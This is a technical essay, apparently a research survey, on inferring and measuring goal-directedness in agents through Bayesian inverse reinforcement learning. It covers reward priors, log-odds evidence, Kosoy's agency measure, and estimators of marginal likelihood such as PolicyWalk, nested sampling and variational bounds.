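A sparse reward can need a long description. On a board of 100 by 100 cells, a reward of 1 on ten cells scattered at random is sparse, but listing the cells takes about 111 bits. A reward equal to minus the number of moves to the top right corner is non-zero on 9,999 cells, but like the chessboard reward, it is short to describe because a simple formula defines it.

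In practice, many rewards are dense but have some structure. In one experiment, Choi and Kim divided a grid of 576 cells into 36 square regions and gave every cell in a region the same reward, so 36 numbers determined all 576 rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pairs sparsity with another kind of structure, low rank. In the simplest low-rank table of rewards, every state's row is a multiple of the same row.

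The distance formula also has the same optimal policy as a sparse reward of 1 in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. With no obstacles, an optimal robot takes a shortest path to the corner under either reward, so we can't tell from its behavior whether its reward is sparse or dense.

An agent's mistakes could show whether its reward is sparse or dense. With γ = 0.9, a correct move one step from the corner is worth 0.9 more than a wasted one under either reward. Twenty steps away, the gap is 0.12 under the sparse reward and 7.9 under the dense one. A Boltzmann agent with the sparse reward would make most of its mistakes far from the corner, and one with the dense reward would make most of them nearby.

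### The trap of the zero reward

Any simplicity prior gives its highest weight, or close to it, to a reward of zero everywhere. Under the Boltzmann rule, an agent with that reward chooses at random. An aimless system can therefore have the highest posterior mass on simple rewards, as on the nine-cell board.

Suppose a spike-and-slab prior on the reward for A puts half its weight on exactly zero and spreads the other half evenly from −5 to 5. With β = 1, the posterior probability that the reward is zero is 0.6% after eight As in ten choices, 84% after three As in ten, and 98% after 250 As in a thousand.

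Including the zero reward can also make random behaviour count as evidence for an agent. Suppose a system picks each of four outcomes 250 times in a thousand choices. The model with unknown frequencies predicts this record 8.6 nats worse than random choice does, because the equal frequencies have to be estimated from the data. The spike-and-slab agent model gives half its weight to random choice from the start, so it does only 0.7 nats worse. With equal prior odds between these two models, the probability of an agent is 99.96%, even though the choices look random.

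An observer can fix this by moving the zero reward from the agent model to the goal-free model. If the agent model keeps only the slab, and the goal-free model splits its weight between random choice and unknown frequencies, the probability of an agent drops to 3.5%. Moving the zero reward isn't always enough. In the first row of the earlier table, hardly any reward is exactly zero, yet every agent in the model behaves almost at random. The agent model must also require a reward to influence action by some minimum amount before counting it as a goal.

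### Sparsity as the measure itself

Xu and Rivera base their measure on a comparison of priors. They generate random policies, policies that are optimal for dense rewards, and policies that are optimal for sparse rewards. For a dense reward, they draw an independent number between −1 and 1 for every transition. For a sparse one, they give a reward to only k transitions. They can then use their probability ratio to compare sparse rewards with dense ones, or either kind with random choice.

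A world with two cells shows how the ratio behaves. In each cell the agent can stay or cross to the other, and rewards belong to cells. Each of the four deterministic policies has probability 1/4 under random choice. If both cells have random rewards, the best policy is to go to the better cell and stay there, so the two policies that settle in one cell each have probability 1/2 and score 2. Always staying and always crossing both score 0.

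If only one cell has a reward, the same two policies come up equally often, because a positive reward attracts the agent and a negative one repels it. Each policy's ratio of sparse to dense is then 1, so sparsity adds no information.

In the small deterministic environments with ten states and four actions, every state had an action that left the agent where it was. Optimal policies stayed in place less often than random ones and passed through states with more exits. A logistic classifier told the two apart about as well as a neural network did, and combining features improved accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points over using the best features alone.

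A random policy stays put in at least a quarter of its states on average, whereas an optimal one usually needs only a loop or one good place to stop. So staying in place less often does reflect optimisation in these environments. The classifiers may have failed to separate sparse from dense rewards because the sparse rewards weren't very sparse. Xu and Rivera drew the number of rewarded transitions, k, evenly from 1 up to the total number of transitions, so on average about half had a reward.

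In random deterministic environments without a guaranteed way to stay put, optimal policies were spread nearly as evenly as in the environments with random transition probabilities. But this test was fairly coarse. If those environments also had ten states and four actions, there were about a million deterministic policies, and Xu and Rivera sampled 10,000. The most common policy would appear about twice if the spread were perfectly even. If only a tenth of all policies could ever be optimal, it would appear three or four times, which is hard to distinguish from the one to three times they observed.

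Xu and Rivera ran the taxi experiment in a standard simulation with 500 states and six actions. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards, with about 1% of states rewarded, and 50 on dense rewards, for 10,000 episodes each. This time graph neural networks could distinguish the two groups, with low error on held-out policies, but Xu and Rivera ran into difficulty when they applied these classifiers to other policies.

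The classifiers rated policies trained on the taxi's ordinary reward as strongly dense, although that reward (20 points for a delivery, with small penalties along the way) is fairly sparse. Xu and Rivera suggest that this is because a taxi can collect the delivery reward only once, while an agent can loop through a rewarded state repeatedly. They also used tree search to improve the taxi policies, expecting a higher score, but the search policies scored about the same, and lower with less accurate classifiers. Then, in each state where a policy stayed put, they replaced its action with one that moved, with probability one half. The classifiers were even more confident that these altered policies came from dense rewards.

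The most damaging test swapped the simulation's six actions in pairs throughout a policy, which reversed every move and exchanged picking up with dropping off. The policy's rating stayed the same. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were measuring how often a policy stays in the same state. They put the generalisation tests in an appendix and call them inconclusive, but the main text is more optimistic.

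In their last experiment, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, on a set of school maths problems. Some copies learned from the prediction error on every token, which served as a dense reward, and others from the error on one or ten random tokens per sequence. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the copies by their internal activations. On copies fine-tuned on a different set of problems, the classifier ranked one-token training as sparsest, then ten-token, then dense. It also labelled a model trained on human-style preferences between answers as sparse, with about 66% accuracy.

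The ranking is a real result about training but has little to do with goals. The error on a randomly chosen token equals, on average, the mean error over all tokens, so both kinds of copy are trained on the same objective, and the sparse kind gets noisier updates. In an MDP, by contrast, a sparse reward is a different objective from a dense one. The classifier probably detects the noise in the training signal, or its effect on how far the weights move.

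### Subtracting the goal's complexity

Xu and Rivera chose sparsity because it is easy to sample, and compare it with a measure that uses description length instead. Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, defines the agency of a policy π as

g(π) = max over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)].

K is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, U is a utility function, and M is a universal computer that fixes the agent's prior beliefs about its environment. The minimum is over every policy π′ that earns at least as much expected utility as π under those beliefs. The score is the complexity of the simplest such policy minus the number of bits needed to describe U. It is high if U has a short description but every policy that does as well as π requires a long program.

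The zero reward gives a score of about zero, because every policy earns the same under it, including the shortest one. A reward that copies the policy also gives a score of about zero, because it has roughly as many bits as the policy itself. A rock scores about zero because doing nothing takes a very short program. A random table of moves takes many bits to describe, but short programs do just as well at any simple goal. Kosoy conjectures that randomly generated policies score low on average.

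The measure also distinguishes pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A player that loses every game is no better at winning than the shortest program is, so its score must come from some other utility, such as losing.

The weak point is that planning programs can be short. In the artificial code for the nine-cell board, the robot that heads for the top right corner scores 18 − 4 = 14 bits if policies can only be tables, but 6 − 4 = 2 bits if they can also use the planning command. The interpreter bound of Orseau and colleagues applies here too.

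A commenter on Kosoy's article raised the general problem that a program that searches through all plans for the best one is short, whatever the utility function. In chess, for example, a short program can play perfectly by searching the complete game tree, if running time is ignored. It does at least as well as any champion, so a champion's score for winning can't exceed the length of the search routine.

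Kosoy replied that the unbounded measure is only a toy model and that a realistic one would count computing time. If each doubling of running time counted as one more bit, a search through the roughly 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions would add about 146 bits to the search program's complexity, and a champion could score up to that much more. As with the speed prior, the result depends on how heavily running time is penalized.

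Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann about how far behaviour can reveal a goal. She accepts that a rock has no natural utility function, but expects the inferred utility to become stable as the score becomes very high. Her first exact version of this claim was false, because changing the utility in situations that the agent never brings about leaves its behaviour optimal. A reader suggested this counterexample, and Kosoy accepted it. She has proposed ways to weaken the claim.

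### The prior as a choice of observer

All these priors can be defended, but they give different scores. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of them. They argue that nobody can check any of these four conditions without first making a commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

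The prior over rewards determines whether a system meets the condition about goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues point out that the zero reward is consistent with every system, and that people rule out such goals with extra principles such as Occam's razor or maximum entropy. They conclude that whether a system meaningfully has a goal depends on a reference point "whose choice is arbitrary".

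Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later. The zero-reward example also depends on the noise model, since under the Boltzmann rule a zero reward fits only random behaviour. They could fairly reply that the Boltzmann rule is one more commitment. The examples show that some choice is necessary, but not that the choice is arbitrary, and there are reasons to doubt that it is.

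Data can count against a prior. MacKay treats each prior as a hypothesis about the world and compares priors by their evidence, the probability each assigns to the observed data. On the ten choices, the prior from −5 to 5 has about 100 times the evidence of the prior from −500 to 500. If an observer watched ten unrelated systems with similar records, the factor would be about 10²⁰, too large for the choice between those two widths to be a matter of taste. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power, in the spirit of Dennett, might be used to select a frame, and they list this as an open question.

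The prior also matters less when a system acts in many different situations. Suppose the system in the maze faces 100 different junctions and takes the correct exit for goal A at 80 of them. With ε averaged, goal A predicts the record 64 nats better than separate unknown frequencies for each junction. Giving goal A a prior weight of one in a million would subtract 13.8 nats from this lead, leaving about 50. For the ten choices, reducing goal A's weight from 1/4 to 1/40 was enough to reverse the result. Frame-dependence is therefore a serious problem for short or repetitive records but a smaller one for long, varied records, as long as the goal-free model doesn't contain a planner.

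The exponential prior over rewards made exactly the same predictions as the goal-free model for every possible record, so no data could determine whether to call it a prior over goals or a prior over habits. To choose between them, an observer has to specify which rewards count as goals, for example only those that stay the same from one junction to the next.

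## Whether the evidence measures a degree or a certainty

A system can pursue a goal weakly and still leave no doubt that it pursues one. In the maze with 100 junctions, the goal-A model led by 64 nats even though the system took the wrong exit one time in five. Over 1,000 junctions, the lead would have been about ten times as large, with no change in the system's goal or skill. The log odds therefore depend on both how strongly a goal guides behaviour and how many choices the observer has seen.

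### How the evidence accumulates

Each model predicts every action from what came before it, and the probability of the whole record is the product of those predictions. The log odds are therefore a sum with one term per action:

ln M_g − ln M_d = Σ ln [M_g(aₜ | past) / M_d(aₜ | past)].

An action raises the total if the agent model gave it a higher probability than the goal-free model did, and lowers it otherwise. *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models* similarly describes the comparison in terms of each model's accumulated one-step-ahead prediction errors.

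Suppose the agent model gains 0.1 nats per action on average. With equal prior odds, the probability of an agent is 99.3% after 50 actions and 99.995% after 100. A system whose goal yields 1 nat per action reaches the same probabilities in a tenth as many actions, but after 100 actions both systems' probabilities are too close to 1 to distinguish them.

With more data, the average gain per action usually converges to a fixed number. For models without adjustable parameters, *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* gives this number as the difference between the two models' distances from the truth. A model's distance from the truth is the extra log loss from using it instead of the true probabilities. Unless the difference is zero, the log odds go to plus or minus infinity, and the posterior goes to 1 or 0.

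The posterior can stay between 0 and 1 if both models eventually make the same predictions. This is why the system that chose between left and right stayed at 50%. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) gives an example with a fair coin, where one model allows any probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 and the other allows any probability. The posterior for the narrower model settles at 5/6.

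But two models that are equally far from the truth can still produce extreme posteriors. Yang and Zhu also compare a model that gives a fair coin a 40% chance of heads with one that gives it 60%. One of the two, determined by chance, gets more than 99% of the posterior in about 73% of records with 1,000 tosses and in about 99% of records with a million.

### A detour that outscores a direct trip

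The experiments of Orseau and colleagues show this effect. The triangle that wandered to the blue balloon in 66 steps had log odds of 11.49 nats in favor of being an agent, while the one that went straight to the magenta balloon had 6.85. The wandering triangle's odds were about 100 times higher.

The wanderer took 30 more steps than the 36 of the shortest route, and each step away from the balloon takes a second step to undo, so it made at least 15 mistakes. The direct trip contained no mistakes. Its directness even counted against it, because a device that keeps reacting in the same way predicts a straight trip fairly well. Orseau and colleagues remark that the trip's device description is relatively simple.

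The two trips differ in difficulty as well as length, so a hypothetical case gives a cleaner comparison. In this case, an observer already has goal A in mind and every junction is new, so the goal-free model gives each of the four exits a probability of 1/4. One system takes the one correct exit at all ten junctions it meets. With ε averaged, its log odds are 10 ln 4 − ln 11, or 11.5 nats. Another system takes the correct exit only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Its log odds exceed the first system's after about 260 junctions and reach 50.9 nats after 1,000.

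### Four ways to normalise the score

The table shows several scores for both systems and for a third that is also perfect but has junctions where two of the four exits are equally good. The expected gain is the average advantage over random choice at the best-fitting ε, assuming the observed frequencies are the system's true policy.

| System | Log odds | Log odds per action | Expected gain per decision | Share of ln 4 | Share of a perfect system's gain |
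|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, one good exit, 10 junctions | 11.5 | 1.15 | 1.39 | 100% | 100% |
| Right 40% of the time, one good exit, 1,000 junctions | 50.9 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 4% | 4% |
| Always right, two good exits, 10 junctions | 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 50% | 100% |

Dividing the log odds by the number of actions ranks the weak system last again. The detour scores 0.17 nats per action, and the direct trip scores higher if it took 39 steps or fewer (Orseau and colleagues do not give its length). However, the score still depends somewhat on the length of the record. The perfect system scores 1.15 per action over ten junctions but 1.34 over a hundred, because the penalty for not knowing ε is spread over more actions. Dividing also makes the score depend on what counts as an action. If an observer logs a robot's position ten times a second instead of once, and the extra entries are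 predictable under both models, the score per action drops to a tenth.

The expected gain per decision is MEG divided by the number of decisions. More data make this estimate more precise without pushing it upwards, which is how a measure of degree should behave. But the number alone does not show how much data it is based on, since two lucky trials and two thousand perfect ones both give the maximum. It also compares the system only with random choice, so a habit that happens to lead to the goal scores as high as pursuing the goal.

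Another approach is to test every system from the same start states, for the same number of decisions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B on grids from 7 to 15 cells wide with six densities of obstacles, and found that the share of optimal moves fell as grid width or obstacle density increased. The same model would therefore look more goal-directed if tested on small grids with few obstacles than on large grids with many.

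They then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any measure. Matching grids on size, density and path length may therefore be enough, at least for this model and this kind of task.

Two systems that start in the same state reach different states as soon as they make different moves. An observer could instead score a single move from each state and then reset the system. This makes the states exactly the same for both systems, but it also counts states that a system would never enter by itself. A chess player tested on randomly scattered pieces would be scored mostly on positions that never come up in a game.

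The last two columns divide by the maximum possible gain. Dividing by ln 4 makes environments with different numbers of actions comparable, but leaves the third system at 50% although it never made a mistake. Dividing by the gain of a perfect system with the same goal raises it to 100%, but this ratio becomes unstable as the goal gets easier. If three of four exits are good, a perfect system gains only 0.29 nats per decision, so small errors in the estimate become large errors in the ratio. If all four are good, the ratio is zero divided by zero.

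### When the goal-free model learns the route

So far every junction has been new. Suppose instead that the experimenter returns the perfect system to the start after each trip, so that it passes the same ten junctions each time. A goal-free model with separate frequencies for each junction then predicts the route better with each trip. Over n trips, it assigns the n choices at each junction a joint probability of 6/((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)).

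| Trips | Log odds for an agent | Log odds per action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 51.9 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 113.9 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 180.2 | 0.018 |

The system behaves perfectly throughout, yet its score per action falls towards zero. Its total score grows only with the logarithm of the number of trips, because the table of frequencies never gives complete certainty. *Consistency of Bayes factors for linear models* (2025) describes a similar asymmetry in regression. The evidence for the larger of two models grows exponentially with the number of observations if that model is true, but the evidence against it grows only as a power of that number if the smaller model is true.

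The agent model is the smaller of the two models. When behavior matches none of the listed goals, each action therefore counts against the agent model by a fixed amount, whereas when behavior matches a listed goal, each further action counts less and less in its favor. A steady preference for B over C and D, which no listed goal explained, could thus lower the agent model's posterior from 0.42 to one in eight million.

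If the list of goal-free models includes the exact policy, the lead stops growing, because the models' average can fall behind that policy only by a fixed amount. There are 4¹⁰ ways to assign one exit to each of ten junctions. If each way has equal weight, an agent model that allows no mistakes leads by 13.9 nats after the first trip, and the lead stays at that value.

The log odds per action then measure how much a goal improves prediction beyond what the goal-free class can ever learn. For a finite table on a fixed route, that improvement is zero. The observer can learn something new about the goal only in situations for which the table has no data.

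### Easy goals, small worlds and different routes

Even a perfect optimiser gives little evidence of goal-directedness if its goal is easy to achieve, as the junctions with two good exits and the larger goal regions in CliffWorld show. Similarly, a person living in a desert could desperately want to stay on dry land without doing anything that shows it.

A small environment also limits the score. Since MEG has a maximum for each decision, a mouse with one choice between left and right can't score above 0.69 nats, however strongly it prefers cheese. The system that takes the right exit 40% of the time scores higher than that in a maze with 13 junctions. The limit also depends on how finely the observer records actions. If the mouse's choice is recorded as one of 360 compass headings instead of left or right, the maximum is 5.9 nats.

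The score also depends on which states a policy visits. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* warns that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if they act differently in the start state. For example, two robots with the same goal might each start in front of two doors. The left door leads to 100 junctions, each with only one correct exit on the way to the goal. The right door leads to a courtyard where no move affects the goal. The robots have the same policy everywhere except at the doors, where one always opens the left and the other always opens the right.

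The robot that goes left can score up to 139 nats. The other can score at most 0.69 nats, for its choice of door. It would have navigated the junctions just as well, but the observer never sees it there. Dividing the score by the number of decisions doesn't fix this, because the problem is where the robot made its decisions.

### Changing the environment

An observer who can rearrange the maze doesn't have to wait for the robot to enter the informative part. Kenton and colleagues build their test of agency on such interventions. In their example, a mouse stands on ice, so it moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.7. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or makes slips more common than normal steps,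 choosing left becomes better.

One such change can provide more evidence than any number of repetitions. Suppose the mouse has chosen right 20 times, and the goal-free model has a single context. Both models have predicted these choices equally well, so a 21st choice of right would not help distinguish them. Now suppose the experimenter moves the cheese to the left, and the mouse learns this and chooses left. The model with the goal of getting cheese gave this choice a probability of 21/22, and the goal-free model gave it 1/22, so this single action adds 3.0 nats of evidence for the goal. After 1,000 earlier choices of right, it would add 6.9 nats.

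The goal-based model's advantage fades again if the experimenter only repeats the same change and the goal-free model has the cheese's location as an input. Each new kind of change, such as altering the ice, restores the advantage because the goal-free model's table has no entry for the new situation.

Interventions can also separate what a system wants from what it uses to get it, which MEG can't do. Kenton and colleagues would test whether the mouse values its position for its own sake by cutting the link between position and cheese and then changing the ice. A mouse that cares only about cheese would no longer have a reason to adapt, so a mouse that still adapts values the position itself.

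However, this test gives a yes or no rather than a degree, so a mouse that responds to a slight shift in the odds counts the same as one that responds only to a drastic shift. The proof that the method finds the right agents also assumes that they act optimally after every change, which excludes the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* adds that the result depends on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms, so the same mouse can count as an agent in one version of the model but not in another.

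A natural combination would be the average gain per decision over a fixed set of altered environments. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests computing MEG under interventions but leaves this to future work. The alterations would bring the robot in front of the courtyard to the junctions, and the average would measure a degree. But the observer would have to choose the alterations, and the score would fall if the system didn't notice them or couldn't learn from them.

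If someone rewires the heater that a thermostat controls so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the thermostat like a policy with frozen weights. They count it as an agent only together with its designers, who would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* credits Amin and Singh with showing in 2016 that an observer who can design environments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The result assumes that the agent sees everything, maximises utility and generalises perfectly to each new environment. It is hard to apply to language models because, according to the paper, they are unlikely to generalise perfectly.

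In a more modest intervention of their own, they placed the useless key on one of two equally short paths, and the model picked it up in 67% of runs.

### Whether certainty is what an observer needs

A defender of the log odds can reply that they express a probability and were never meant to measure the degree of goal-directedness. On this view, an observer wants to know whether to treat a system as an agent, and more observation should make the answer more certain.

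The reply works if the observer only has to choose between two models. With log odds of 50.9 nats, predicting the weak system from its goal is almost certainly better than ignoring the goal, but not much better. Betting on the goal's exit at each junction wins 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With the perfect system, the same bet always wins. An observer deciding whether to rely on a system or guard against it needs to know this difference, but can't learn it from the posterior, which is practically 1 in both cases.

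Rajcic and Søgaard ask how strongly a mouse must want cheese before it counts as wanting it. If the goal-free model can't learn the behaviour, even the slightest steady pull towards the cheese will, with enough data, bring the posterior probability that the mouse wants it close to 1, so the threshold is almost zero.

The certainty can also be misleading. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) re-examined a well-known comparison of nine economic models, in which one model had a posterior of 99%. They resampled the data 1,000 times. Some model passed 99% in 35% of the resampled data sets, but which model did so varied among five of the nine. In their analysis of linear regression, the risk of overconfidence is greatest when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, have a lot of flexibility that they don't share, and underestimate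 the variability of the data. Agent and device models easily meet the first two conditions, and a goal list that leaves little room for mistakes meets the third.

The winning model may also predict badly, as it did for the random walk on the grid. In a more extreme example, *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* compares the hypothesis that a success rate equals some value with the hypothesis that it lies anywhere below that value. If the value is 1% and the system succeeds 100 times in a row, the evidence favours the first hypothesis by 101 to 1, even though both hypotheses gave that result a tiny probability.

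The agent model's posterior over the error rate ε is a better candidate for the degree. After ten right exits out of ten, an observer who started with a uniform prior can be 95% sure that the perfect system's error rate is below 24%. After 400 right exits out of 1,000, the same observer can be 95% sure that the weak system's error rate is between 57% and 63%. These ranges don't overlap, and longer observation narrows them instead of raising the score. They still depend on whether the list of goals includes the right one and on how difficult that goal is. If two of four exits are good, a system that chooses at random has an error rate of only 50%.

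## Computing the evidence

Most of the agent models scored so far had only a few candidate goals, so the evidence was a short sum. If each of the board's nine cells can have any reward between −1 and 1, the sum becomes an integral over nine dimensions, and every point in that space defines a separate MDP to solve. Most Bayesian IRL methods don't compute this integral, because they can infer a reward without it.

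### Where the evidence cancels

Ramachandran and Amir draw rewards from the posterior with PolicyWalk, a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) algorithm. MCMC algorithms wander at random through the possible answers and spend time at each in proportion to its posterior probability. PolicyWalk has four steps:

1. Lay a grid over the space of reward vectors, pick a grid point R at random, and find the best policy π for it.
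2. Pick one of R's neighbours on the grid, R̃, at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of π under R̃. This is cheap, because for a fixed policy they are a linear function of the rewards. If some action now beats the one π takes, update π with a few rounds of policy iteration, a standard planning method.
4. Move to R̃ with probability min(1, P(R̃ | D)/P(R | D)), and otherwise stay at R. Then go back to step 2.

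The evidence drops out in step 4. Both posteriors have P(D) as their denominator, so the ratio is

P(D | R̃) P(R̃) / (P(D | R) P(R)).

Ramachandran and Amir say that the normalising constant is hard to compute, but that their samplers "only need the ratios of the densities at two points".

For the direct path on the nine-cell board, with the four corners as the only candidate goals, a walk at the top right corner accepts a proposed move to the bottom right with probability 0.0040/0.0324, or about 12%. In the long run, it spends 86.1% of its time at the top right. Multiplying all four likelihoods by a thousand would make the evidence a thousand times larger but would not change the walk's behavior, so we can't infer the evidence from the places it visits.

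Later samplers are faster but also leave out the evidence, P(D). *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduced ValueWalk, which proposes Q-values and computes the reward from them, so it never has to plan. On a grid of 144 cells, ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds per effectively independent sample, compared with 246 seconds for PolicyWalk. The paper drops P(D) for the same reason as in 2007.

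### Constants that no longer cancel

An error in a constant factor is harmless if the factor cancels in step 4, but an error in the prior's normalization changes the evidence. Ramachandran and Amir print the Laplace prior as exp(−|r|/(2σ))/(2σ), which integrates to 2 instead of 1; the factor in front should be 1/(4σ). Over N states the prior integrates to 2^N, so the evidence is N ln 2 nats too high. On nine cells that is 6.2 nats, enough to raise the probability of an agent from 50% to 99.8%. On 144 cells it is 100 nats. Their Beta prior is also missing a factor, 1/(πRmax) per state.

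Ignoring the normaliser of the likelihood is more serious. "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" writes the likelihood as exp(βE)/Z, where E is the sum of the Q-values of the observed actions. It then merges Z and the evidence into a single constant, and ignores that constant when proving that PolicyWalk converges quickly. But Z is a product of sums over all the actions the agent could have taken, and those sums depend on the reward, so Z doesn't cancel in step 4.

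The proof still holds despite this, with different constants, because it requires rewards of order 1/N, and Z varies only by a bounded factor when rewards are that small. A sampler that followed the formula literally would be affected more. With β = 1, the four Q-values on the direct path add up to 30.95 for the top right goal. A reward of 1 in every cell makes every Q-value 10, for a total of 40. Without Z, this constant reward fits the path about 8,500 times better than the top right goal does, whereas with Z it fits about eight times worse.

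Some of the error doesn't show up in the resulting policy, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which actions are best. It does affect the evidence, though. Without Z, four moves would have a "probability" of about e³¹, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

ValueWalk also has a factor of this kind: to turn a prior on rewards into a prior on Q-values, it multiplies by a determinant that depends on γ and the transition probabilities. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving the determinant out made no significant difference to their samples. On the nine-cell board, if the best policy always ends up staying in one corner, the determinant is 1 − γ = 0.1, so leaving it out would make the evidence ten times too high.

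### Estimating the evidence from samples

Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing*, review the main families of estimators.

The simplest way to estimate the evidence is to draw rewards from the prior and average their likelihoods. The estimate is right on average, but it can be badly wrong in almost every run. Suppose one goal in 10,000 explains a long record of behavior and the others do no better than chance. An observer who draws 1,000 goals will miss the right one 90% of the time and see no evidence of an agent. In most of the remaining runs, the estimate will be about ten times too high.

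The harmonic mean estimator needs only posterior samples, which PolicyWalk could supply. It works because the average of 1/P(D | R) over the posterior is exactly 1/P(D). Rewards with tiny likelihoods contribute heavily to this average, but posterior samples rarely include them. On the direct path, each of the four corners contributes a quarter of the total, including the bottom left, which has only 0.4% of the posterior. About 70% of the time, 100 independent samples will miss that corner, and the estimated evidence will typically be a third too high. If one sample lands there, the estimate will be about 30% too low.

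Wide priors make the harmonic mean estimate less accurate. For the ten choices, posterior samples would be nearly the same with a prior of ±500 on A's reward as with ±50, so the harmonic mean would give about the same evidence for both, although the true values differ by a factor of ten.

*Machine learning assisted Bayesian model comparison* (2021) reduces the variance by training a distribution φ to resemble the posterior. The estimate of 1/P(D) is then the average, over posterior samples, of

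φ(R) / (P(D | R) P(R)).

If φ is exactly the posterior, every sample gives the same correct answer. Since the prior density now appears in the formula, a tenfold wider prior lowers the estimate tenfold, as it should. An error in normalizing the prior, such as letting it integrate to 2 per state, would also carry directly into the estimate. The main danger is a φ wider than the posterior, because the ratio can become enormous in the tails. *Learned harmonic mean estimation of the marginal likelihood for multimodal posteriors* (2026) extends the method to posteriors with several peaks, which are typical in IRL.

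Thermodynamic integration moves gradually from the prior to the posterior. The observer raises the likelihood to a power t between 0 and 1, samples from the resulting distribution at several values of t, and uses

ln P(D) = ∫₀¹ E_t[ln P(D | R)] dt.

For the direct path, the average log likelihood is −6.16 at t = 0 and −3.77 at t = 1. The trapezium rule with only these two points estimates the log evidence as −4.97, while the exact value is −4.67. Adding a point at t = ½ gives −4.73. The method needs a separate, well-mixed set of samples at each t, which takes a lot of computation when every sample involves planning. With a wide prior, the integrand also changes very quickly near t = 0, and a coarse grid misses the change.

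Nested sampling was designed to compute the evidence. It starts with n rewards drawn from the prior, then repeatedly removes the one with the lowest likelihood and replaces it with a draw from the part of the prior where the likelihood is higher than that of the removed reward. Each replacement shrinks the remaining prior mass by a factor of about e^(−1/n). The evidence is the sum of the removed likelihoods, each multiplied by the prior mass lost at that step. If the plausible rewards occupy a fraction e^(−20) of the prior, nested sampling with n = 100 reaches them in about 2,000 replacements, whereas simple draws from the prior would hit that region about once in 500 million attempts.

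The hard part of nested sampling is drawing samples from the prior whose likelihood exceeds a given threshold. Martino and Llorente (2026), in *Nested Sampling*, think this can be harder than sampling from the posterior. They also warn that vague priors can make the method perform poorly, that improper priors make it unusable, and that regions of equal likelihood complicate it. Such regions arise with the ε-greedy agents of Orseau and colleagues. If the best action is always unique, the likelihood depends only on how many moves were optimal, so ten moves allow only 11 different values and most reward functions have the same likelihood as others. The Boltzmann rule mostly avoids such ties when rewards vary continuously.

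In physics, the method works in fairly high dimensions. *Improving Bayesian inference in PTA data analysis* (2025) reports an uncertainty of about 0.01 in the log evidence on a 50-dimensional problem. But the likelihood in inverse reinforcement learning requires solving an MDP, which is a different computational burden, and 50 dimensions are only enough for a seven-by-seven board with one reward per square.

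Instead of estimating the evidence for each model separately, an observer can run one random walk that jumps between the agent model and the goal-free model. With equal prior odds, the share of time the walk spends in the agent model estimates the posterior probability of an agent. Llorente and colleagues say that such walks are hard to tune and can mix poorly. If the log odds are 20 nats, the walk will practically never visit the less probable model, so it can't measure the odds.

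### The variational bound

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The observer chooses a convenient family of distributions q(R), such as Gaussians, and adjusts q to maximise

F(q) = E_q[ln P(D | R)] − KL(q ‖ P(R)).

Here KL(q ‖ p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q/p) under q, which is zero only when q and p are the same. F is called the evidence lower bound because

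ln P(D) = F(q) + KL(q ‖ P(R | D)),

and the last term can't be negative. The bound is exact if q is the true posterior. Otherwise it is too low, by an amount the observer can't compute without knowing the posterior.

For the direct path, if q puts all its weight on the top right corner, F is −3.43 − ln 4 = −4.82, which is 0.15 nats below the exact value. For the robot that walked in a loop, a q that puts all its weight on the most probable corner gives a gap of 0.79 nats, because that corner has only 45.5% of the posterior.

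A loose lower bound on ln M_g makes a system look less goal-directed than it is. The goal-free models used so far have exact formulas for M_d, so if the observer bounds only ln M_g, the log odds are too low by the full gap between ln M_g and the bound. This gap is largest when many different rewards explain the behaviour, so the log odds are underestimated more for a system whose exact goal is unclear than for one whose goal is obvious. The gap can also add up over states, so 0.1 nats per state comes to about 14 nats on 144 cells. If the observer uses lower bounds for both models, the log odds can be too high or too low.

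### Variational Bayesian IRL from 2021 to 2026

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) applies variational inference to IRL with a method called AVRIL. The first term of the variational bound depends on the Q-values for every reward that the approximate posterior q might produce, so computing it directly would require repeated planning. AVRIL avoids this by using one neural network to give the mean and variance of the reward in each state, and another to give a single estimate of the Q-values. A third term, with weight λ, favours Q-values whose implied rewards are probable under q.

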